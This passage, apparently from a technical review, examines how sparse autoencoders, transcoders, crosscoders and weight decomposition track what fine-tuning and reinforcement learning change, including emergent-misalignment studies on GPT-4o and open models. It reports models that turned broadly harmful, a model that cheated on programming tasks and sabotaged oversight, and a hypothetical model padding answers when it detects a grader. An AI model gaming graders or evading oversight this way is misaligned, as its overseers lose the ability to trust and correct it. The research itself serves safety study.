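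### Cross-layer transcoders

If a property matters at ten successive layers, ten separate transcoders may each learn a latent for it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains how a cross-layer transcoder avoids this duplication. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that feedforward layer and all later ones:

ŷ_m = Σ W_dec(l→m) f_l, summed over layers l ≤ m

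In 2025, Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another and the model's output on a single prompt. To trace a prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values and add an error term to each layer's reconstruction:

y_m = ŷ_m + e_m

The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations exactly, but it would do so with any transcoder, however poor, because the error term e_m is defined as whatever the transcoder missed. Without the error terms, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). An explanation that leaves them out therefore describes a model that often gives a different answer from the original.

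Other replacement models have matched their original models more closely on narrower material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on the paper's own prompts, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports 90.2% for an image model on pictures of icons. Both used ordinary transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders aren't clearly better. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), the two kinds behaved very similarly in an image model, and both did worse when they replaced every layer on all parts of the image.

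Letting latents write to later layers can also hide steps in a computation. Georg Lange and colleagues demonstrated this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), using a small network that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of single steps that produced the same output. Common sparsity penalties encourage this because skipping an intermediate step leaves fewer latents active. They also found preliminary evidence in real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

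In the hypothetical coding model, an early layer might detect a grader, a middle layer might combine this with the type of task, and a late layer might make the model pad its explanation. A cross-layer transcoder could represent all three steps with one early latent that writes directly to the late layer. If training then weakened the middle step, the early latent's value and decoder would stay the same, and the change would appear in the late layer's error term.

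### Relating SAE latents to the model's weights

Liu and Deng keep the SAE but interpret its latents through the language model's weights, without running the model on text. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. This shows which tokens the latent would promote if its direction reached the output unchanged. They classify a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

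On average, 24.01% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three parts of the token test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Llama's average on Liu and Deng's attention test, described earlier, was also much lower than Gemma-2-9B's. But the low token scores in Llama's early layers partly reflect the choice of matrix. Llama uses separate matrices for incoming and outgoing tokens, while Gemma uses one for both. When Liu and Deng compared Llama's encoders with the incoming-token matrix, many early latents passed, but almost none did after the first third of the model.

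These percentages aren't an absolute measure of how many latents are meaningful, because Liu and Deng set each threshold for the decoder test at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. At most half the latents in that layer could therefore pass. The differences between layers depended much less on the threshold. The test also predicted causal effects. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable latent did.

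This method's advantage for studying training is that it uses the model's own weights. If later layers began responding more strongly to the grading direction, an analyst could keep the latent fixed and recompute these scores with the new weights. The scores might show the change even if the latent's value had stayed the same. But they cover only the next layer's attention and the direct path to the output, so they could miss a latent that acts through several layers in between.

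### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights and doesn't train a substitute for any layer. In current versions, each unit is a very simple matrix, u_c v_cᵀ. Applied to an input x, it produces (v_c · x)u_c, so it reads one direction and writes another. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), one of the newest methods, describes its components in these terms. A weight matrix W is the sum of many such pieces and a remainder:

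W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the earliest of these methods, used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, kept the top few, and trained them to reproduce the original output. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the same three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, few of them should be needed for any input, and each should be simple. It learns how important each component is for an input and tests this by removing random amounts of the unimportant ones.

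Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the most damaging removals. Let I_c(x), between 0 and 1, be the importance of component c on input x. Each component is multiplied by a mask m_c, which can take any value from I_c(x) to 1, and D is the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output with the masked weights. The objective is then

L = β₁D(worst masks) + β₂D(random masks) + β₃ΣI_c(x)^p + β₄F + β₅‖Δ‖²

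The first two terms require that unimportant components can be removed in any combination. The third limits how many components are important on each input, F penalises components that are important too often, and the last keeps the remainder small. The β's weight the terms, and the positive constant p shapes the sparsity penalty.

The requirement about combinations is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose a weight of 3 links grader mentions to padding. A misleading decomposition could have ten components with a weight of 3, one for each kind of grader, plus a component of −27 to correct the total. On an exam, the exam component alone gives the correct weight of 3. But if the masks also switch on the code-review component, the weight becomes 6 and the output is wrong.

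This seems to work in practice. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times their usual number, the decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, whereas transcoders used nearly every latent they were given. The similar counts don't establish that every run found the same components.

Their model, with 67 million parameters and four layers, was the first full language model that anyone had decomposed in this way. Earlier work had decomposed only a single layer of GPT-2 Small. By comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters. The four-layer model needed an average of 205 components per token, across 24 weight matrices. With only the important components active, its next-token loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level it had reached after 8–12% of its training.

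The components add up to the weights, but an explanation that uses only the important ones leaves something out. A longer search for damaging masks also found combinations of supposedly unimportant components that mattered a great deal. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

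### More than one way to divide a matrix

A weight matrix can be decomposed in more than one way. Suppose a matrix passes on two inputs unchanged, concern for tests and concern for approval. It can be written as the sum of one component for each concern, or as the sum of one component for their total and another for their difference. If the two concerns usually appear separately, the first decomposition usually needs only one component at a time, while the second needs both. If they always appear together at equal strength, their difference is zero, so the second needs only one component and the first needs both. The preferred decomposition, the one that needs fewer components at a time, therefore depends on the text the analyst uses, even when the weights are fixed.

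Absorption can also survive the requirement about combinations. Let p be a parent feature and c its child, at right angles and each of length 1, and suppose the matrix turns them into outputs a and b:

W = a pᵀ + b cᵀ = a(p − c)ᵀ + (a + b)cᵀ

The first description needs both components when parent and child are present. In the second, the component that reads p − c receives 1 − 1 = 0 on that input, so switching it on or off makes no difference. The other component writes a + b by itself. If the child never occurs without the parent, the second description gives the same outputs with fewer important components. This arithmetic assumes that both features are always at full strength, and it doesn't show how often trained decompositions absorb features.

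The simplicity penalty doesn't settle the matter either. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some components combined two unrelated computations, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. They also have a procedure for grouping components into larger units, which depends on a setting α. For two equally common components, where q is the probability that one is important when the other is, the procedure merges them roughly when

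α < (q / (1 − q)) × (log₂k) / 2

and k is the number of groups. With 10,000 groups and q = 0.5, the limit is about 6.6. An analyst who sets α to 5 reports one unit, and an analyst who sets it to 8 reports two. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune this setting carefully, and mostly interpreted the components without grouping them.

### What a gradient step does to a component

Weight components still have a better claim than latents to be what training acts on, because they are made of the quantities that gradient descent changes. The update to a matrix from one token even has the same form as a component:

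ΔW = −η g xᵀ

where x is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If a component has strength s and directions u and v of length 1, the gradient step on s alone is −η(u · g)(v · x). The component grows stronger if it reads something present in the input and writes something that lowers the loss, which is close to what selection is supposed to mean.

But the update reads the whole of x, which need not match the direction that any component reads. Suppose a matrix has one component that turns grader mentions into padding and another that turns Python code into Python-style output, both with strength 1. Training rewards padding on a Python task that mentions a grader, so x = (1,1) and g = (−1,0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the matrix changes as follows:

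[1 0; 0 1] → [1.1 0.1; 0 1]

The links from graders to padding and from Python to padding have both grown by 0.1, but the Python link belonged to neither component. An analyst could report that the first component strengthened and turned slightly toward Python, or that it strengthened and a third component appeared. Gradient descent updates every weight, and those updates are the same under either description.

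Deliberate edits don't have this problem, because a person chooses which component to change. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one component to make their model complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but less well than a small weight update trained for the same purpose, and they acknowledge picking a favourable example.

Researchers could measure how much ordinary training works through a model's existing components by decomposing the model, training it further, and calculating how much of ΔW they could reproduce by changing only the components' strengths. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each 768-by-768 attention matrix, which has 589,824 entries, at most 1,024 components. Changing their strengths could therefore reproduce at most about 0.2% of a random change's squared size. A real update should easily exceed this because it depends on the same kind of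 activations that the components take as input, so a run of similar length on unrelated data would be a fairer baseline. If 40% of the change from training that produced score-chasing were reproducible this way, compared with 10% for the baseline run, that would be evidence that the score-chasing training had worked largely by strengthening and weakening components the model already had.

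## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to measured features

Despite the faults of dictionaries, researchers who compare models before and after training keep finding small numbers of interpretable latents that changed, and some of these latents control the behaviour that the training produced. This is the best evidence for treating latents as units that training selects, but its strength depends on the experiment. Researchers can compare activations before and after training to show that a latent changed, and steer the finished model to show that the latent's direction affects behaviour. Neither method can show that training produced the behaviour *by* strengthening the latent, since the we上ights may have produced it through another mechanism and also changed the latent. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the latent during training.

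### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied how narrow training made OpenAI's GPT-4o broadly harmful. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. They trained control copies on correct answers. They then asked every copy 44 questions that might elicit harmful answers. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. The control copies did not become misaligned.

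Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training relied on a representation the model already had.

To look for it, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from the model's original training. They compared each latent's average value on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents that rose most across nine misaligned models. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each latent's direction. Ten of them produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%.

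The most effective of the ten latents activates on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get past a model's refusals by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. Adding its direction to GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice.

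The latent was also good at detecting misalignment. Its rise separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from all the aligned ones. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good training data, it rose substantially once 5% of the data was bad. The models' misalignment scores were still zero at that point. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although this model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. (It did deceive and sabotage oversight more often on other tests.)

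These results hold across many fine-tuned models, but the main ones all come from a single SAE. They show that the search is robust to the choice of training data, but do not show that it is robust to another seed or dictionary size.

The ranking by increase also makes it hard to treat a rise as a sign of selection. Nine latents rose more than the toxic persona latent, and none of them was among the ten that most affected misalignment.

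Steering has a similar limitation because researchers can choose its strength. Suppose fine-tuning raised a model's activations along some direction by 1, and researchers had to subtract 5 to make the misaligned answers disappear. The original increase of 1 might still have contributed little to those answers. Subtracting exactly the measured increase would be a stricter test.

Misalignment also doesn't seem to be a single quantity. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm latent did make it less accurate. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of faults, and no mixture matched the effect of steering with any one latent. Training may have strengthened several latents together, or something the dictionary can represent only as a combination of latents. Measurements with a frozen dictionary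 would show the same kind of result in both cases, because it can represent a change only with the latents it already has.

Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 steps on either secure code or correct health advice. Both nearly eliminated the misaligned answers, but after continued training, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training can therefore change the broad misalignment at least partly independently of the tendency to write insecure code, as it would have to if they were separate units of selection. This result concerns behaviours, though, and doesn't establish that the toxic persona latent is one of the units.

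### Persona latents in open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, instead of with the original model, so changes that any medical training would cause should cancel out.

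Only 7–27% of the latents changed, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total change. Of the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases, the majority responded to particular tokens or to the layout of a conversation and had no obvious connection with misalignment. But in all four models, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while latents for refusals, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant fell.

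Vetter and colleagues read the latents' descriptions and chose 126 to steer, of which 25 induced misalignment. One latent in Gemma 3, which activates on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, the researchers steered three of the models with random latents from the 200 that had risen most. The random latents produced average misalignment rates between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents.

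The control is good evidence that descriptions help researchers find latents that affect misalignment. It is also evidence that most latents that rise during misaligned training have little effect on misalignment. The size of a latent's rise did not correlate with its effect under steering, so an analyst can't identify what training selected by picking the latents that changed most.

A latent's ability to induce misalignment also did not predict its ability to remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the latents that were most effective at inducing misalignment failed to realign the fine-tuned models across all three fields. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the latent matches the mechanism driving the model's misalignment. If so, the latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 could cause misaligned behaviour without being the mechanism through which fine-tuning produced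 it.

Increasing latents whose activation had fallen during fine-tuning also reduced misalignment. In Llama, adding the direction of a latent for statements about being an assistant cut misaligned answers after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%. An analyst could describe the same training as strengthening a villain or as weakening the assistant, and support either description with a successful steering experiment. This would fit the persona selection model, in which the two are rival characters, but it makes it harder to identify a single latent that training selected.

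Three of the four Llama latents that induced misalignment had also appeared in an earlier search by Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen. Both searches used the same Llama SAE, so the agreement shows that different selection methods lead to similar latents, but not that a new dictionary would contain them.

Vetter and colleagues then asked where these latents come from. The models' original training data isn't public, so they used a million web pages from an open collection instead. They ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 latents. Sarcastic opinion writing and stories about villains and domination were common near the top. This shows what kind of text activates the latents, but not that such text created them.

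Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 highest-ranked pages for a latent raised that latent in 21 of 23 cases, but the models often produced something like web text instead of answering questions. Even after the researchers cleaned up the pages and turned them into answers to suitable prompts, raising a persona latent was not enough to make the models coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

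New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages worked better, giving Gemma 3 a misalignment rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs written from random pages. Pairs based on one Gemma model's latent also misaligned the other Gemma model, which has a different dictionary. Choosing training data with a latent can therefore change what a model learns, but the effect seems to depend on what the data says and how it is written rather than on one entry in one dictionary.

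### Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good example answers. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics problems, and passed activations from before and after fine-tuning through the same SAE. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed latents to zero quickly lowered the model's accuracy on another mathematics test, while setting random latents to zero had little effect.

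The 100 latents account for a quarter of the change, so "concentrated" is a fair description, but most of the change lay elsewhere. The random control is also rather weak, because a latent that changes a lot on mathematical text is probably already active on such text, and most random latents are not. Removing equally active latents that had not changed would better test whether the changed ones were special.

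Zhang, Wang and colleagues also put worked examples into the original model's prompt, without changing any weights. Of the 100 latents that changed most in this experiment, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most under fine-tuning. The researchers used the latents that respond to worked examples to predict how strongly fine-tuning would affect other subjects. The predicted scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance in three models.

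Successful prediction of this kind counts in favour of latents. The overlap between the effects of prompting and training was also much smaller for raw activation entries than for latents. But the overlap among latents makes a change in a latent after training weaker evidence that training selected it. A latent that rises when a model merely reads worked solutions may track the kind of text the model is processing, and it can rise after training for the same reason.

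### Reinforcement learning and the format of answers

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed latents through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received a reward only if its answer was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a box.

Fixed-SAE Track uses a single SAE trained on pooled activations from the original model and 12 later checkpoints, rather than on the original model alone. Each latent therefore keeps the same direction across checkpoints, and the dictionary can learn directions that appear only during training.

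About ten latents changed substantially. Those that rose responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps, while those that fell responded to units, the objects mentioned in a problem, and connecting phrases. About 86% of the total rise occurred in the first 50 training steps. The researchers measured these latents on the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, so the rise was not simply caused by a change in answer format.

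They then added the directions of the latents that had risen to the original model's activations. At the best strength, the results were close to those of reinforcement learning:

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

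Du and colleagues say that steering recovers about 80% of reinforcement learning's gain, although in these figures steering slightly exceeds it. Most of the gain came from using the wrapper, because the share of answers correct in any format hardly changed, with differences well within the margin of error. The latents are therefore good candidates for what the training strengthened, but they seem to reflect mainly a formatting habit.

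Reasoning was harder to add by steering. Another group of latents seemed to be involved in arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting latents made almost no difference. But setting the arithmetic latents to a high value in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 for reinforcement learning. These latents stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the original. Sustaining a calculation may depend on how the weights maintain activity over many tokens, which adding a fixed direction doesn't reproduce.

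The original model may also have had most of the ability already. Du and colleagues found 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original version of that model solved all 29 at least once. In these cases, training made existing solutions more likely rather than creating new ones, which fits a selection account. Another 2,000 training steps did improve the main model's reasoning somewhat, raising the share of answers that were correct in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

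### Repeating the measurement with another dictionary

Du and colleagues checked more thoroughly than most whether their result depended on the dictionary. They trained five SAE designs on the same activations and compared the directions that rose most. Among the three sparse designs, the best matches had an average similarity of about 0.30, well above the 0.05 expected for random directions but far below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Formatting rose and content fell in all five designs.

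The seed tests would lead one to expect this pattern. The claim that training strengthened directions involved in formatting still held when the dictionary changed, whereas the claim that it strengthened latent 4974 applies to only one dictionary. This is encouraging for theories of selection, but it makes the unit of selection a loosely defined group rather than a single latent.

Changing the training method also changed which latents rose most. Two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, each produced a list of the latents that rose most, and the overlap between the lists was 0.28, measured as the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in either. For the latents that fell most, the overlap was 0.61. The best-known latents moved in the same direction under both methods, but not always by similar amounts.

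The residual is a bigger gap in the evidence. In the main experiment, the pooled dictionary left 52% of the variance unexplained before training and 54% afterwards. Such a small difference makes it unlikely that the dictionary had stopped working, but it doesn't show how much of the change from training the dictionary missed. The steering results suggest that the dictionary captured most of what mattered for formatting, but there is less reason to think it did so for reasoning.

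Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a different kind of evidence for stability in *SAEPO*. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, then kept the SAE frozen while they trained the model with reinforcement learning. They ran the same text through the original and trained models. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 latents that fired most often in the original model were still among the top 1,000 after training.

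These figures show that training left the most common latents in place, but they are a poor measure of how much those latents changed, because a latent could double in strength and still count as unchanged. The measure also covers only the most frequent 1.5% of the dictionary, so it would probably miss a disposition that appears only when a prompt mentions a grader.

Reconstruction also got somewhat worse. On mathematical text, the average cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction fell from 0.957 to as low as 0.932, which Zhao and colleagues reasonably describe as a modest decline. For a typical activation, that decline raises the share of squared length outside the direction of the reconstruction from about 8% to about 13%. By this measure, though, the part that the dictionary misses grew by more than half, and an analyst who looked only at the latents could overlook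 whatever caused that growth.

### Crosscoders and features that look new

An SAE trained before fine-tuning has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning creates. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models at once to address this. Its encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and produces one list of latent values. Each model has its own decoder, so a latent can contribute different amounts to the two reconstructions. If d_O and d_T are a latent's decoder directions for the original and trained models, a simple measure of which model it belongs to is

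r = ‖d_T‖ / (‖d_O‖ + ‖d_T‖)

A latent that both models share equally has r = 0.5, and one that appears only in the trained model has r = 1.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to reproduce a stronger model's worked solutions and rewarded the other for correct final answers. On a common-sense test, supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 76.1%.

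In all three models, supervised fine-tuning produced many latents that seemed to belong only to the tuned copy, and reinforcement learning produced few. Shi, Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts features the original model already has. A third crosscoder design, trained on the original and both tuned copies of a Qwen model together, showed the same pattern.

The conclusion is plausible, but the two kinds of training differed in learning rate as well as objective. Supervised fine-tuning used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times that of reinforcement learning, so some of the difference in the number of new latents may reflect how far the weights moved rather than the objective.

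Crosscoders can also label old features as new. Minder and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2025, and it follows from the penalty that many crosscoders use, including those of Shi, Han and colleagues. The penalty on a latent with value f is

λf(‖d_O‖ + ‖d_T‖)

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with strength 0.15 in the original and 1 in the trained model. Let c be the latent's contribution to the original model's reconstruction. The part of the loss that depends on c is

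(0.15 − c)² + λc

If λ is 0.4, the crosscoder's loss is smallest at c = 0, because dropping the original model's small share reduces the sparsity penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. The feature's contribution to the trained model shrinks only from 1 to 0.8, so r is 1, and the analyst reports a new feature when training had strengthened an old one. That difference is crucial for a theory of selection.

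A concept can seem new even when it hasn't changed. If its strength is 1 in both models, a single shared latent incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two separate latents, one for each model, incur the same total, λ + λ. Because the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, the crosscoder may learn two separate ones, making it look as if training removed one feature and added another. Limiting the number of active latents helps, because separate latents use two of the allowed number instead of one.

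Both errors could make supervised fine-tuning appear to create more new latents than it does. Researchers can check for them by restoring the supposedly missing latent's decoder direction for the original model and testing whether the latent then helps reconstruct that model's activations.

Shi, Han and colleagues also trained separate crosscoders at five checkpoints and compared the 50 latents most specific to the trained model at each one. The lists overlapped heavily during supervised fine-tuning but hardly at all during most of reinforcement learning, which they interpret as continual reorganisation. They note that separately trained crosscoders may number the same latent differently, but they do not explain how they matched latents between checkpoints. Even if the matching was sound, the low overlap could have another cause. If few latents are specific to the model trained by reinforcement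 learning, the top 50 will have very similar scores, and small errors will change which latents make the list.

Finally, they looked for latents that help reinforcement learning generalise beyond mathematics. They selected questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, and found latents that were more active in the trained model on these questions. They kept only the latents that appeared for all five general tests, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these latents to zero made the trained models fail on 14–46% of the selected questions, and raising them in the original models made those models answer 12–56% correctly.

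These effects are hard to interpret because of how the researchers selected the questions. The original model got every selected question wrong, so any change to its answers could only raise its score. Random guessing on questions with four options would raise it from 0% to 25%. PIQA, a test of physical common sense that the researchers did not use to choose the latents, has two options per question, so guessing would give 50%. Raising the latents gave 28% and 33% on PIQA. The selection also affects the trained model's results, but there any damage could only lower the score, because that model got every selected question right. A comparison with equally active random latents would help, as would results on all the questions, but the study reports neither.

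### Interfering with a direction during training

To find out whether training works through a latent, researchers can repeat the training while controlling that latent's direction. Suppose the examples that teach a model to give bad medical advice call for an amount u of some direction, the weights supply w, and the researchers add s during training. With a loss of ½(u − w − s)², gradient descent changes w at a rate proportional to

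u − w − s

Suppose training favors a strength of 1 along a direction linked to misalignment, and the weights initially supply none of it. If researchers add nothing, the amount the weights supply rises from 0 to 1. If they add 1 throughout training, the loss doesn't push the weights to supply the direction, and the amount stays at 0. The model should then lack the trait when the researchers stop adding the direction after training. If it still becomes misaligned, training must have produced the misalignment in another way.

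Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied this idea in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as malice and flattery. They found each vector by comparing a model's activations when it showed the trait and when it did not, much as Nghiem and colleagues did for their seven trait directions. Adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning made the model less likely to acquire the trait.

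Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction during training so that the model can't use it to reduce its loss. Vetter and colleagues list the method among the proposed defences against emergent misalignment. If the model still learns the narrow task but no longer becomes broadly misaligned, the broad misalignment probably depended on that direction.

Adding a vector during training gives better evidence of selection than steering a finished model, because it changes what training does. A large vector may hinder learning in general, so researchers should repeat the run with a random vector of the same size and check that the model learns the narrow task equally well. They should also try vectors for related traits. If vectors for malice, sarcasm and power-seeking all prevent misalignment equally well, researchers have identified a shared region of the activation space rather than a specific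 trait.

If removing a broad latent's direction had no effect, training might still have used a narrower latent that had split from it or absorbed part of its direction. Researchers would have to remove the broad latent and all such narrower ones together before concluding that the direction didn't matter.

Zhao and colleagues used latents to assign credit to individual tokens during reinforcement learning. Normally, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, based on the answer's reward. Their method, SAEPO, adds a score for each token by comparing the latents active on it with those active in correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A token gets extra credit if its latents are more like those in the correct answers.

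SAEPO raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on six mathematics tests from 36.0% to 39.3%, averaged over three runs. Reversing the score lowered accuracy, so the score was informative. In a further comparison, an SAE reached 40.1%, while an autoencoder without a sparsity requirement reached 38.5%.

This shows that latents can help direct training toward useful parts of an answer, but not that the credited latents became stronger. The extra credit changes the gradient, but the kernel still determines how the update spreads through the model. An SAE trained on general web text and one trained on the model's own mathematical answers both worked, so the method doesn't seem to require any particular set of latents.

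Supervised directions such as persona vectors don't depend on a dictionary's size or seed, and absorption doesn't affect them. The trait directions Nghiem and colleagues used also outperformed SAE features as a warning of emergent misalignment. But someone has to name the trait first and, as with a probe, supply examples of it.

A dictionary can suggest traits that nobody had thought to name. Wang and colleagues had no obvious reason to look for sarcasm in a model trained on bad car advice. Yet even when they compared latents only on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the 100 whose activation rose most. An analyst could use such a list to choose which directions to block in a second training run, then judge from the results which ones were necessary for training.
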